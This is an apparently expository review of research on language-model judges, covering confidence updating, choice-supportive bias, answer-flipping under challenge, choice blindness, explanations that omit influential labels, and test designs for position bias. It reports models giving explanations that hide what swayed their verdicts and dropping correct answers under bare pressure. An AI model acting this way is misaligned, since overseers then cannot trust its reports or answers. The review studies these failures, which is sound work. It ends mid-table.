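Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with this rule. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, agreement changed its confidence by about 1.1 times the correct amount on average, and disagreement by 2.6 times. In the example, a drop 2.6 times too large would lower the confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers.

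Under the same rule, the model should give up its answer only if the adviser's accuracy, a, is greater than the model's original confidence, c, because that is exactly when its new confidence falls below 0.5.

| Adviser's accuracy | Model should switch if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

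An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than random chance, and Gemma's prompt included this fact. Gemma still gave up most answers in which it had less than 0.77 confidence.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement when it could see its first answer, by a factor of about 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing the answer. The boost and the overreaction nearly cancelled out, leaving its final confidence only 0.09 too high on average. A tester who looked only at this condition might conclude that Gemma weighed the advice well. GPT-4o's overreaction outweighed the boost, leaving its confidence 0.25 too low. It changed 83.8% of its answers after disagreement even when it could see them.

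### How models describe what they chose

Choice-supportive bias can also affect how a model describes its options. Psychologists have found that people tend to misremember good features as belonging to the option they chose and bad ones as belonging to the option they rejected. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted this work for language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. In one test, 17 models chose between pairs of options with ten features each, then had to say which option each feature belonged to. Most models matched good features to the correct option more accurately when it was the one they had chosen. The full list was still in the conversation, so the mistakes came from misreading it rather than forgetting it.

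In a second test, models did not need to recall anything. A model chose one of two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features that the researchers had assigned at random. An evaluating model then saw both candidates and the decision, and interpreted the neutral features. GPT-4o scored these interpretations from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral features unfavourably, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The researchers also gave the task to 284 people, most of them graduates, whose average scores were 2.11 for chosen options and −2.17 for rejected ones.

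Random assignment keeps the neutral features comparable, but the chosen candidate probably had more attractive good features or less serious bad ones. An evaluator that sees these might reasonably interpret a neutral feature such as "works alone" as independence in a strong candidate and aloofness in a weak one. This would produce the same gap even if the evaluator had no attachment to the decision.

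The standard prompt used the words "was chosen" for a candidate, without naming who chose. Adding "by you" raised the average score for the chosen option from 2.3 to 3.5 and lowered the score for the rejected option from −1.6 to −2.3. This widened the gap between them from 3.9 to 5.8 points, but about two thirds of the wider gap was already present when the prompt didn't attribute the choice to the evaluator.

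The paper labels its measures of spread, which reach 2.09 points, as standard errors, but the reported test statistics fit much better if they are standard deviations over 50 runs. In that case, the increase of 1.9 points is more than five times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, an increase of that size could easily be due to chance. All 19 models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

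### Can training remove the bias?

An overlapping team then tried to train the bias away by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 on 2,500 artificial examples (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*). In 2,000 of them, the model had to evaluate the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. The other 500 rewarded answers that followed the stated facts.

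In the test with neutral features, the gap between chosen and rejected options shrank from 4.30 to 0.23 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 5.37 to 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1. Across the four models, it shrank by 94.3% on average. Qwen3-235B's gap had little room to shrink because it was only 0.46 before training. The bias in assigning features to options fell by 81.5% on average.

Training may not have been necessary for the first of these improvements. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced the gap on neutral features by 88.2% on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B it worked slightly better than the training. The instruction was much less reliable in the memory test, where it made Qwen's bias about six times as large.

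The training examples also taught the models to classify each feature as positive, negative or neutral before evaluating it. A model that learns to describe every neutral feature in neutral words will score close to zero for both options, even if an earlier choice still influences its decisions. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models became more willing to change a wrong answer.

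### Dropping a correct answer

Models also do the opposite and abandon their answers when challenged. This has been known since 2023, when Philippe Laban and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?" after they had answered a question. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) reports that challenges of this kind, which contain no evidence, always lowered overall accuracy. Older models tended to apologise as they changed their answers. Kim and Khashabi report that newer models seldom apologise and instead change or discard their original reasoning to fit the objection.

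"Are you sure?" signals disapproval without giving a reason. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instead tried to test an argument with as little social pressure as possible. They had each of seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options of multiple-choice questions. In a new conversation, the same model answered the question. If it was right, it saw one of these arguments and had to answer again. The test used 2,052 MMLU questions, at temperature zero and with reasoning modes switched off.

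The table shows how often the models dropped their correct answers. In the second condition, the prompt added that the model had written the argument in an earlier session. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how much this remark multiplied the odds of dropping the answer.

| Model | Unattributed argument | Argument labelled as the model's own | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
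| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 1.2 |

The length of the argument had little effect on average, with rates of 48.4% for one-sentence arguments and 50.2% for ten-sentence ones. The subject mattered far more. Models dropped 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, where it is easier to make a plausible case for another option.

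These rates reflect more than the force of the arguments. The prompt asked what the correct answer was "given this new reasoning", which suggests that the answer should change. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not ask the question again without an argument, or with an argument for the answer the model had already given. They also tested only correct answers, some of which were probably lucky guesses that almost any argument would change. Neither the prompt's wording nor the lucky guesses are likely to explain a rate of 97.3%, but both could affect the rates for the models at the bottom of the table.

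The effect of the label is easier to interpret because the question, the answer and the argument stay the same. The label raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average. When the arguments had no label, models dropped about as many answers after their own ten-sentence arguments (50.2%) as after those of other models (48.6%). The increase therefore seems to come from being told who wrote the argument rather than from a familiar style.

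A model could also have a good reason to respond to the label. The prompt included the fact that the model had produced the argument when "asked the same question", but left out that it had been told to defend a wrong option. From this, the model could reasonably infer that it had reached different answers in two sessions, which would suggest that its answer was uncertain. Some of the 7.1 points may reflect this inference rather than a bias towards its own text. A tester could check by disclosing the instruction to defend a wrong option and seeing whether the label still had an effect.

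### A rebuttal in conversation and a comparison side by side

Kim and Khashabi compared two ways of presenting the same disagreement. For each of eight models, they collected between 328 and 594 disagreements with another model over the answer to a question, and arranged for the tested model to be right in about half of them. In the conversation version, the tested model saw the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up to its own answer. In the side-by-side version, a new prompt showed both pieces of reasoning as "First Response" and "Second Response", without saying that one was the tested model's own.

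| Model | Adopted the other answer in conversation | Adopted the other answer side by side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |

If attachment to an earlier choice were the main influence, models should keep their answers more often in the conversation, where the answer is presented as their own. Only GPT-4o-mini did so. The other seven changed their answers more often in the conversation, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them.

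Position bias could account for some of the difference. Kim and Khashabi do not report swapping the two responses in the side-by-side test, and their description suggests that the model's own response always came first. This could have raised or lowered the side-by-side figures.

The wording of the challenge had an even larger effect. The models adopted the other answer in 24.1% of cases when a formal request to assess some reasoning contained only that answer's letter, and in 84.5% when the user wrote "The answer should be C". Neither message gave a reason. Argument quality still mattered in the conversations with full reasoning. In a sample of 319 of these, an independent judge scored the rebuttal slightly higher than the original answer when the model had accepted the rebuttal, and clearly lower when it had not.

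Giving way can improve accuracy. After a full rebuttal, the models abandoned 45.2% of their correct answers but replaced 66.4% of their wrong answers with correct ones. This raised accuracy from 50% to about 61%, and the side-by-side comparison raised it to about 62%. If the rates stayed the same, accepting the revised answers after a full rebuttal would lower accuracy once more than about 60% of the first answers were correct. The limit would be about 64% for the side-by-side comparison and about 55% for the bare assertion.

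### Can one account cover both patterns?

Perhaps models give extra weight to any text that the prompt presents as their own. This would explain why Gemma kept its answer when it could see that answer, why the effect vanished when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, and why adding "by you" made descriptions of the chosen option more favourable. It would also explain why models in *Who Flips?* gave way more often when the opposing argument was attributed to them. It also fits the experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which the label "your own selection" raised scores whoever had made the selection.

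On this account, a model's name can strengthen either side of a disagreement, so the bias doesn't always favor the first choice. But the weight given to the name would have to differ greatly between models. The own-argument label multiplied the odds of giving way by 2.7 for Qwen3.5-4B and by only about 1.1 for Gemma 4. Differences in how close each model's rate of giving way was to 0% or 100% can't explain this gap, because comparing odds largely corrects for them.

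The account doesn't explain why Gemma also overreacted to disagreement when its first answer was hidden. Gemma then had no text of its own to weigh, and the opposing answer came from another model. The account also doesn't explain why most models changed their answers more readily in conversation than when the answers were presented side by side, or why a bare assertion was more than three times as effective as a formal request containing the same letter.

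When GPT-4o received no advice, seeing its first answer multiplied the odds that it would keep that answer by about 77. When the adviser disagreed, seeing the answer multiplied those odds by only 1.4. A fixed bonus for its own answer could produce both figures only if the disagreement outweighed the bonus on nearly every question. At least two effects are therefore needed. Kumaran and colleagues agree, and propose a bias towards the model's own visible answer and a separate oversensitivity to contradiction.

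They suggest that the oversensitivity may come from training on human ratings, which can reward a model for deferring to other people's views. However, they point out that simple deference should also exaggerate the effect of agreement, and Gemma responded to agreement almost correctly. They did not compare models trained with and without human ratings, so the cause is still unknown.

The order of the conversation may also explain why models give way to objections. In all of these conversations, the objection came last, so a model that gave extra weight to the most recent text would give way to it, whatever its source. To test this, a researcher could put the answer and the objection in a single prompt, reverse their order, and attribute each in turn to the model and to someone else. If recency matters, the model's choice should change with the order, and if ownership matters, it should change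 with the attribution.

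## Do a model's reasons explain the choice it made?

People often explain a choice they never made, and language models sometimes do the same. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence about what produced a verdict. Researchers test whether the stated reasons are the real ones by either telling the person or model something false about the choice, or changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

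### Explaining the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point at the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had not chosen.

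People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap that people later said they had suspected raises the figure to at most 26%. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how often people noticed. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would spot such a swap.

Raters who did not know which choices were genuine found the explanations for real and swapped choices equally emotional, detailed and certain. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as the dark hair of a woman they had rejected for a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. The card trick can show that a person's reasons for a single choice were wrong, which the stockings experiment could show only from group totals.

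Accepting a swap can also change what people choose next. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 2013) repeated the trick with 40 people, who also rated the faces and then chose again from every pair. They chose the same face as before in 93.3% of the normal cases and 56.6% of the swapped ones. Among swaps that nobody noticed, the figure was 43.8%, so people more often chose the face they had first rejected. That last figure may exaggerate the effect, because people with weak preferences may be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. The 56.6% figure avoids this problem because it includes every swap.

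### Fifty people and two hundred swapped responses

In a single-author preprint, Wu adapted the trick to annotation, in which people compare AI responses to produce training data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the response they had rejected, tell them they had selected it and ask why it was better. The page showed neither the other response nor any letter labels.

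The annotators reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators reported none of their four. One annotator chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, this annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu also sorted the written reasons by which response they described.

| What the annotator wrote | Swaps | Share |
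|---|---|---|
| Said that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the third row clearly shows people defending a choice they never made. The annotators in the second row may have remembered their choice and barely read the new page. Many may not have cared much about either response, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The 91% is a reasonable estimate of how often such a swap goes unreported, but it is much weaker evidence of how often people invent reasons. Language models did the initial sorting, and a human check changed three borderline cases.

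### Telling a model which response it preferred

In the version with language models, Wu tested fifteen models at temperature zero on 200 pairs of responses. After each model explained its choice, the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The control condition used the same remark but named the response the model had actually chosen. Comparing the two conditions can show whether the false attribution changes the replies, but not why a model accepts it. The remark came with a request to argue for the named response. A model that argued for a response it hadn't chosen shows choice blindness only if it missed the mismatch. It may instead have noticed the mismatch and complied with the request anyway, or changed its verdict after rereading the responses.

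A third condition shows how much compliance can matter. The experimenter named the model's choice correctly, then called the other response much better and told the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. (Wu left out two models because a coding error had added the false attribution to the pressure.) Many models that had corrected a false remark about their choice therefore gave up that choice when the experimenter objected to it. Confusion about what they had chosen can't explain this, since the experimenter had just told them. The result fits the earlier evidence that models often abandon an answer when someone contradicts it.

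Wu found that weak preferences were easier to replace than strong ones. Wu called a preference "weak" if the model had chosen the response that human annotators had rejected, which doesn't measure the model's confidence. Weak preferences may be easier to replace because they occur mainly on close pairs, where a model can easily make a case for either response. But a model could also strongly favour a worse response, then accept the false remark because the other response is better. Rerunning the first question, or reading the probabilities of the two letters, would measure the strength of the preference directly.

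### Is there anything for the model to remember?

The main objection to this test is that it doesn't test memory. In the face experiment, the original photograph was out of sight, so people had to rely on memory. In Wu's test, the model's first reply was still in the conversation, so the model could correct the experimenter by rereading it. Moving the question to a fresh session doesn't solve the problem, because a model without access to the first conversation has no past choice to remember. The experimenter's remark would be its only evidence about that choice, so accepting the remark would be reasonable.

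To see how much the models relied on their earlier text, Wu repeated the test with a first turn that contained only a letter and no reasoning. Acceptance of the false remark rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models rejected the remark almost every time in both versions. The abstract mentions the rise to over 50% but not that most models showed no significant increase.

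DeepSeek-R1's letter was still in the conversation, so the model had enough information to reject the remark. A paragraph that argues for response B may have more influence on the next reply than the single letter B. The first choice may also have been less firm because the model made it without writing out any reasons. A cleaner test would let the model reason as before, then delete the reasoning from the conversation and leave the letter, so that the two versions shared the same choice and differed only in whether the reasoning was still there.

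### A secret choice that did not exist

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied a case in which the conversation contained no record of a choice. Shkolnikov showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which one they had chosen.

The text so far determines a model's logits. Every run had the same text up to and including "DONE", so the model was in the same state at that point whether it would later answer 3 or 7. The runs diverged only when the software sampled the final answer. Over many runs, the answers were spread across the ten options.

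Shkolnikov then put a particular choice into the conversation in two ways. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When the software sampled an option and added it to the conversation, the models' later preference followed that option in about 99% of cases. Their explanations followed it too. If the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, the models gave that reason, but they also produced a reason when there had been none.

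Unlike these models, a judge has two answers to compare. Its logits may strongly favour one before it writes anything, and an explanation might correctly name the features responsible. But suppose the judge picks X in seven of ten identical runs and Y in the other three. The content of the answers can explain why it favours X overall, but not why a particular run ended in Y, because the answers were the same in all ten. The judge may still confidently explain in each run why its pick is better.

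A judge's explanation can influence its verdict only if the judge writes the explanation first. Even then, the explanation may leave out whatever shaped it.

### Causes that judges leave out

Some researchers add a cue that might sway a model's choice, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) followed each pair of answers with a sentence giving them made-up dates, 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the recent date and 42% when it had the old one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. None of the explanations mentioned the dates. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

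Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label, including the author's supposed education and ethnicity. The judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and wrote the verdict before the reason. The table shows five results. The shift is the rate at which the judge chose the first text with the labels one way round, minus the rate with the labels swapped.

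| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Stories | 31 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the shift, so the share of verdicts that changed is at least as large as the shift. Random changes should also cancel out on average, so the lack of reruns matters less here than in an order swap. With only 100 pairs, though, a shift of a few points could be due to chance, and all the shifts for gender labels were that small.

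The last column gives the share of all explanations that mention the label, including explanations of verdicts that the label did not affect. A rate of zero means that no explanation of an affected verdict mentioned the label. Gemma's 46% is harder to interpret, because those mentions may or may not be in explanations of verdicts that changed.

For Qwen's verdicts on education and stories, the published figures at least show that no more than about 18% of the explanations for changed verdicts named the label. Each pair produced two explanations, and 13% of the 200 explanations, or 26, named the label. At least 74 pairs changed, and they account for at least 148 explanations. The 18% assumes that all 26 were among those 148.

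Mentioning a label in an explanation doesn't prove that the label mattered either. The author's ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen's explanations of factual verdicts, although swapping the ethnicity labels had almost no overall effect.

The omissions may be partly due to the prompt, which was for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, not of what influenced the judge. A label can also affect what the judge notices in a response. A judge that reads "1950" might look harder for outdated facts, find one and report it accurately. The stated reason would then be only part of the cause. The rates may not apply to current models, as at least half of the six judges date from 2024.

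### When the verdict stays and the reasons change

A misleading label may change a model's explanation without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested for this in models that compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences from the source. The researchers showed the judging models the summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or a placebo, which was a credible-looking badge that carried no information. In another condition, they swapped the labels and then revealed the true ones.

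To compare two explanations, Tapwal and colleagues convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate:

drift = (1 − cos(e₁, e₂)) / 2

e₁ is the embedding of the explanation with exchanged labels, e₂ is the embedding of the one without labels, and cos measures how similar their directions are. Identical explanations have a cosine of 1 and a drift of 0, while a cosine of 0.8 gives a drift of 0.1. The average covers only comparisons where the verdict was the same with and without the false labels, so a change of winner cannot account for the drift.

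Tapwal and colleagues report that false and placebo labels had a substantial influence. They also report that results were much more stable when the judge had to write notes on each summary, with passages from the source as evidence, and then score the summaries from those notes, which it could not edit.

However, the formula doesn't account for chance. A judge that words the same reason differently on every run would show some drift even if nobody changed the labels. The size of the drift is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect from rewording alone, which could be measured by comparing two runs without labels.

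### Asking what an answer relied on

*Did the Model Use That?* tests whether models disclose what influenced their answers when asked directly. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models factual questions together with a user's suggested answer. The models had to end each reply with a line naming any outside information the answer relied on, or saying "none". The task was to answer questions rather than judge responses, but the problem is the same.

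To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They called the suggestion influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once without it. They called it non-influential if the model gave the suggested answer at least three times without it, or had not given that answer even with the suggestion.

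Nine of the eleven models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced their choice. The other two credited it more often, but they also credited it when it had made no difference.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential suggestions that it does not. For GPT-5.5, this is (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, and none of the eleven models scored higher. A model that always credited the suggestion, or never did, would score 0.50.

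With only four attempts, some of the suggestions counted as influential may not have mattered. A model that would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion has a 31% chance of giving it at most once in four attempts. But such cases can't plausibly explain why some models almost never credited a suggestion.

Zhou and colleagues improved these statements by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own replies, after correcting the final line to match the results of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final answers stayed at 0.50, which is chance level, so a reader who saw only the answer could not tell whether the suggestion had influenced it.

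The trained model may have learned to predict which suggestions tend to change its answers, such as those on obscure questions. Such predictions would be useful to a reader, but they wouldn't show that the model can observe what produced a particular answer, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it can.

### What a good defence is evidence of

Suppose a judge chooses X and defends the choice well. By Bayes' rule, the defence should change the odds that its stated reasons produced the verdict by this factor:

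P(a defence this good, if the reasons are real) / P(a defence this good, if they are not)

If the judge can defend either response equally well, the factor is 1 and the defence changes nothing. The face experiment came close to this: raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for genuine and swapped choices. In an example from Wu, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected response A as vague and repetitive. When the experimenter then said it had preferred A, it praised A as direct and focused. A reader who saw only the two defences could not tell which one matched the first verdict.

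The defence may still be good evidence about the responses themselves. If a judge objects that response Y makes an arithmetic mistake in its third step, a reader can check that step. A real mistake counts against Y even if the judge chose X because it came first. If Y makes no such mistake, the reader has grounds to distrust the verdict, though the judge could have chosen the better response and invented a reason afterwards.

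To learn whether the mistake caused the verdict, a tester has to correct it and rerun the comparison in new conversations, where the earlier defence can't influence the result. If the judge then chooses Y much more often than in reruns with the mistake left in, the mistake affected its choice. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge may have described a real flaw that had little to do with its choice.

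## How should a test be run, and how should changed verdicts be counted?

A tester needs several reruns in each order to separate chance from the effect of order, answers by the judge and by other models to isolate the effect of authorship, and a follow-up that varies what the judge is told about its first verdict to isolate attachment to that choice. The tester also needs a rule for counting verdicts that change when the answers swap places. For one judge and one pair of answers, the measured preference for the same answer ranges from 57.5% to 73%, depending on which of the common rules is used.

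### One design for all the tests

The design below combines methods from several studies, none of which used all of them together.

1. **Prepare the answers.** For each question, the tester stores the judge's own answer, a reference answer from another model and a substitute from a third model. Outside labels show whether the judge's answer beats the reference. The substitute should do equally well against the reference and, if the question has one correct answer, reach the same conclusion as the judge's.
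2. **Collect first verdicts.** The judge compares its own answer with the reference five times in each order, then does the same for the substitute and the reference. Every call starts a new session, and the two orders alternate. This takes 20 calls per question.
3. **Continue the conversation.** The tester takes one conversation from each order of each comparison and makes four copies. In the first copy, the tester correctly names the answer that the judge chose and asks for a defence. In the second, the tester names the other answer instead. In the third, the tester asks the judge to explain its view without naming a choice. The fourth is the same as the third, except that the tester has masked the judge's first reply. Each continuation ends with a final verdict, which adds 16 calls per question.

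A test with 200 questions would need 7,200 calls. Because the four copies share a first verdict, a difference between them can't come from different first choices.

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Two calls in the same order | Chance |
| Swap disagreement minus mean rerun disagreement | Order, including any labels that stay in place |
| Votes for the judge's own answer minus votes for the substitute, averaged over both orders | Authorship, if the two answers are equally good |
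| First reply visible against first reply masked | Seeing the earlier choice |
| True report against no report | Being reminded of the choice |
| False report against true report | A wrong claim about the choice |

When the judge's first reply is masked, the measure is how often its final verdict matches its first one. If the judge keeps its verdict more often when it can see that reply, comparing the substitute with the reference shows whether authorship is involved. The judge wrote neither of those answers, so self-preference can't explain a gap between them.

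The final verdict matters most after a false report. If the judge defends the answer the tester named but then returns to its original verdict, it complied with the request without changing its preference. The tester should also record whether the judge corrects the false report.

### Five results from the same judge

The judge discussed earlier picks X with a probability of 0.88 when X comes first and 0.27 when X comes second. If it is called once in each order, it picks X both times in 24% of cases and Y both times in 9%. In the other 67%, its two verdicts differ.

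| Rule | Result for X |
|---|---|
| Use only the order with X first | 88% |
| Average the two orders | 57.5% |
| Count a changed verdict as half a win | 57.5% |
| Drop changed verdicts | 73% |
| Count only double wins, out of all pairs of calls | 24% |
| *The same judge without position bias* | *62%* |

Averaging and half wins agree because they are the same calculation. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing X in the two orders, then:

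p₁p₂ + ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

If the judge can declare ties, averaging the scores from the two orders can give a different result from counting every inconsistent pair as a tie. For example, if X wins in one order and ties in the other, X gets 0.75 points under averaging but 0.5 if the pair counts as a tie.

Dropping changed verdicts leaves only the double wins. In the logistic model, where d is the preference for X and b is the position bias, the odds of X against Y among these are:

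p₁p₂ / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

Dropping changed verdicts cancels the position bias but counts the preference twice, because an answer has to win twice to stay in the data. With a preference of d = 0.5, the odds are e¹ ≈ 2.72, or 73%, compared with e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, or 62%, for a single call without position bias. Dropping therefore exaggerates the preference, while averaging understates it.

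For a single pair with many reruns, the tester can recover the 62% by taking the square root of the odds. This works only as well as the logistic model fits the judge. It fails if the judge never picks Y twice, because the odds are then infinite.

### Dropping verdicts also changes which questions count

Dropping changed verdicts gives more weight to questions where one answer is clearly better, because the judge keeps its verdict more often on those questions. Suppose the position bias is still 1.5. On half the questions the judge strongly prefers model X's answer (d = 4), and on the other half it slightly prefers model Y's (d = −0.5). Without position bias, X would win 68% of the calls. Averaging the two orders gives X 69%, while dropping changed verdicts gives it 81%.

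The judge keeps 92% of its verdicts on the clear questions, which make up half of the test, and only 32% on the other half. The clear questions therefore supply 74% of the remaining data. Taking the square root of the overall odds can't correct for this, because the two halves no longer have equal weight.

A large test with older judges shows how much the rule for counting changed verdicts can matter. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models give advice on 100 interpersonal dilemmas and then judge one another's advice in both orders. They counted changed verdicts as ties, which gave an average gap of 56 points between a judge's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models. Dropping those verdicts instead widened the gap to 82 points.

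With all the judges' votes pooled, dropping changed verdicts widened the gap from 54 to 81 points but made the ranking only slightly more informative: the share of model pairs with clearly different scores rose by one percentage point, to 92%. The results can't show which rule was more accurate, because no one knows what scores these judges would have given without position bias.

Dropping inconsistent verdicts can also make a judge look more biased towards itself. Llama 3 8B scored its own advice 21 points higher than the whole council did when all votes counted. The gap grew to 55 points when only consistent votes counted, and only 26% of Llama 3 8B's verdicts had stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed.

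### Reruns in one order make the wrong answer more precise

If a tester always shows X first, the judge in the example will pick it in about 88% of runs. The standard error of this estimate is about 10 percentage points with 10 runs and about 3 with 100. But more runs bring the estimate closer to 88%, not to the 62% rate at which the judge would pick X without position bias. With enough runs, the tester would be confident of a preference that is mostly due to position.

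*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between the effects of chance and order. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of medical answers on six criteria, three times in each order. In either order, the three runs failed to agree in only about 4% of 4,800 cases. The majority votes for the two orders, however, differed in 17% of cases. More runs in the same order could have removed little of that 17%, because the judges' verdicts were already nearly repeatable. Hosseini and colleagues counted the conflicting votes as ties, or as "neither" for harm and bias.

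### Twenty calls about one dilemma

Before their main study, Zhao and colleagues ran a test that resembles the first stage of the combined design. Each of the 20 judges compared three responses to one dilemma about two friends who had fallen out. The responses were one from Claude 3 Opus, one from GPT-4o, and a deliberately generic two-sentence reply. For each pair, the judge answered five times with each of two prompt wordings, in both orders. The researchers repeated this at three temperatures and with four sets of permitted verdicts.

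They calculated invariability, the share of runs in one order that give the most common verdict, averaged over the pairs. They also matched each of the ten runs in one order with each of the ten in the other, and calculated positional consistency as the share of the 100 combinations that favour the same response. Using all 100 makes better use of the runs than matching the first with the first, the second with the second and so on.

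At temperature zero, 13 of the 20 judges always gave the same verdict when rerun with the options in the same order. GPT-4 Turbo's verdict varied in 7.5% of runs, yet its positional consistency was 100%. Both figures can be true because the permitted verdicts distinguished strong from slight preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo changed only how strongly it preferred a response.

The ten runs in each order also mixed two wordings, so invariability doesn't measure chance alone. Reporting the disagreement among runs with the same wording, separately for each wording, would remove the effect of wording. Subtracting that disagreement from the disagreement between wordings would isolate the effect of wording, as the same method does for order.

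Using only one dilemma is the more serious problem. The same judges were much less consistent in the main study, which covered 100 dilemmas and compared every response with one from Qwen1.5-32B.

| Judge | Same preference in both orders, one dilemma | Same preference in both orders, 100 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 74.6% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50.8% |
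| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 100% | 23.5% |

The average over all 20 judges fell from about 80% to 49.2%. Mistral Large scored below Qwen1.5-32B in the small test, although it was three times as consistent in the main study. Part of the drop probably comes from the generic reply, which was easy to reject in either order. Repeating the calls could not have revealed any of this, because every repetition used the same few responses.

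### How to divide a fixed number of calls

The choice between more questions and more reruns depends on what the tester wants to estimate. For an overall win rate, suppose there are N questions and R runs in each order. The variance of the estimate is:

V_question / N + V_chance / (2RN)

V_question is the variance between questions, after averaging the two orders, and V_chance is the average variance between reruns. The total number of calls is 2RN. If that total is fixed, the second term is also fixed, and only more questions can reduce the first.

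Suppose model X wins half of all calls, so the variance of a single call is 0.25. Suppose also that differences between questions account for 0.08 of this variance, option order for 0.05 and chance for 0.12. The table shows what can be learned from 2,000 calls.

| Questions | Runs | Standard error of the win rate | Disagreement rates it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
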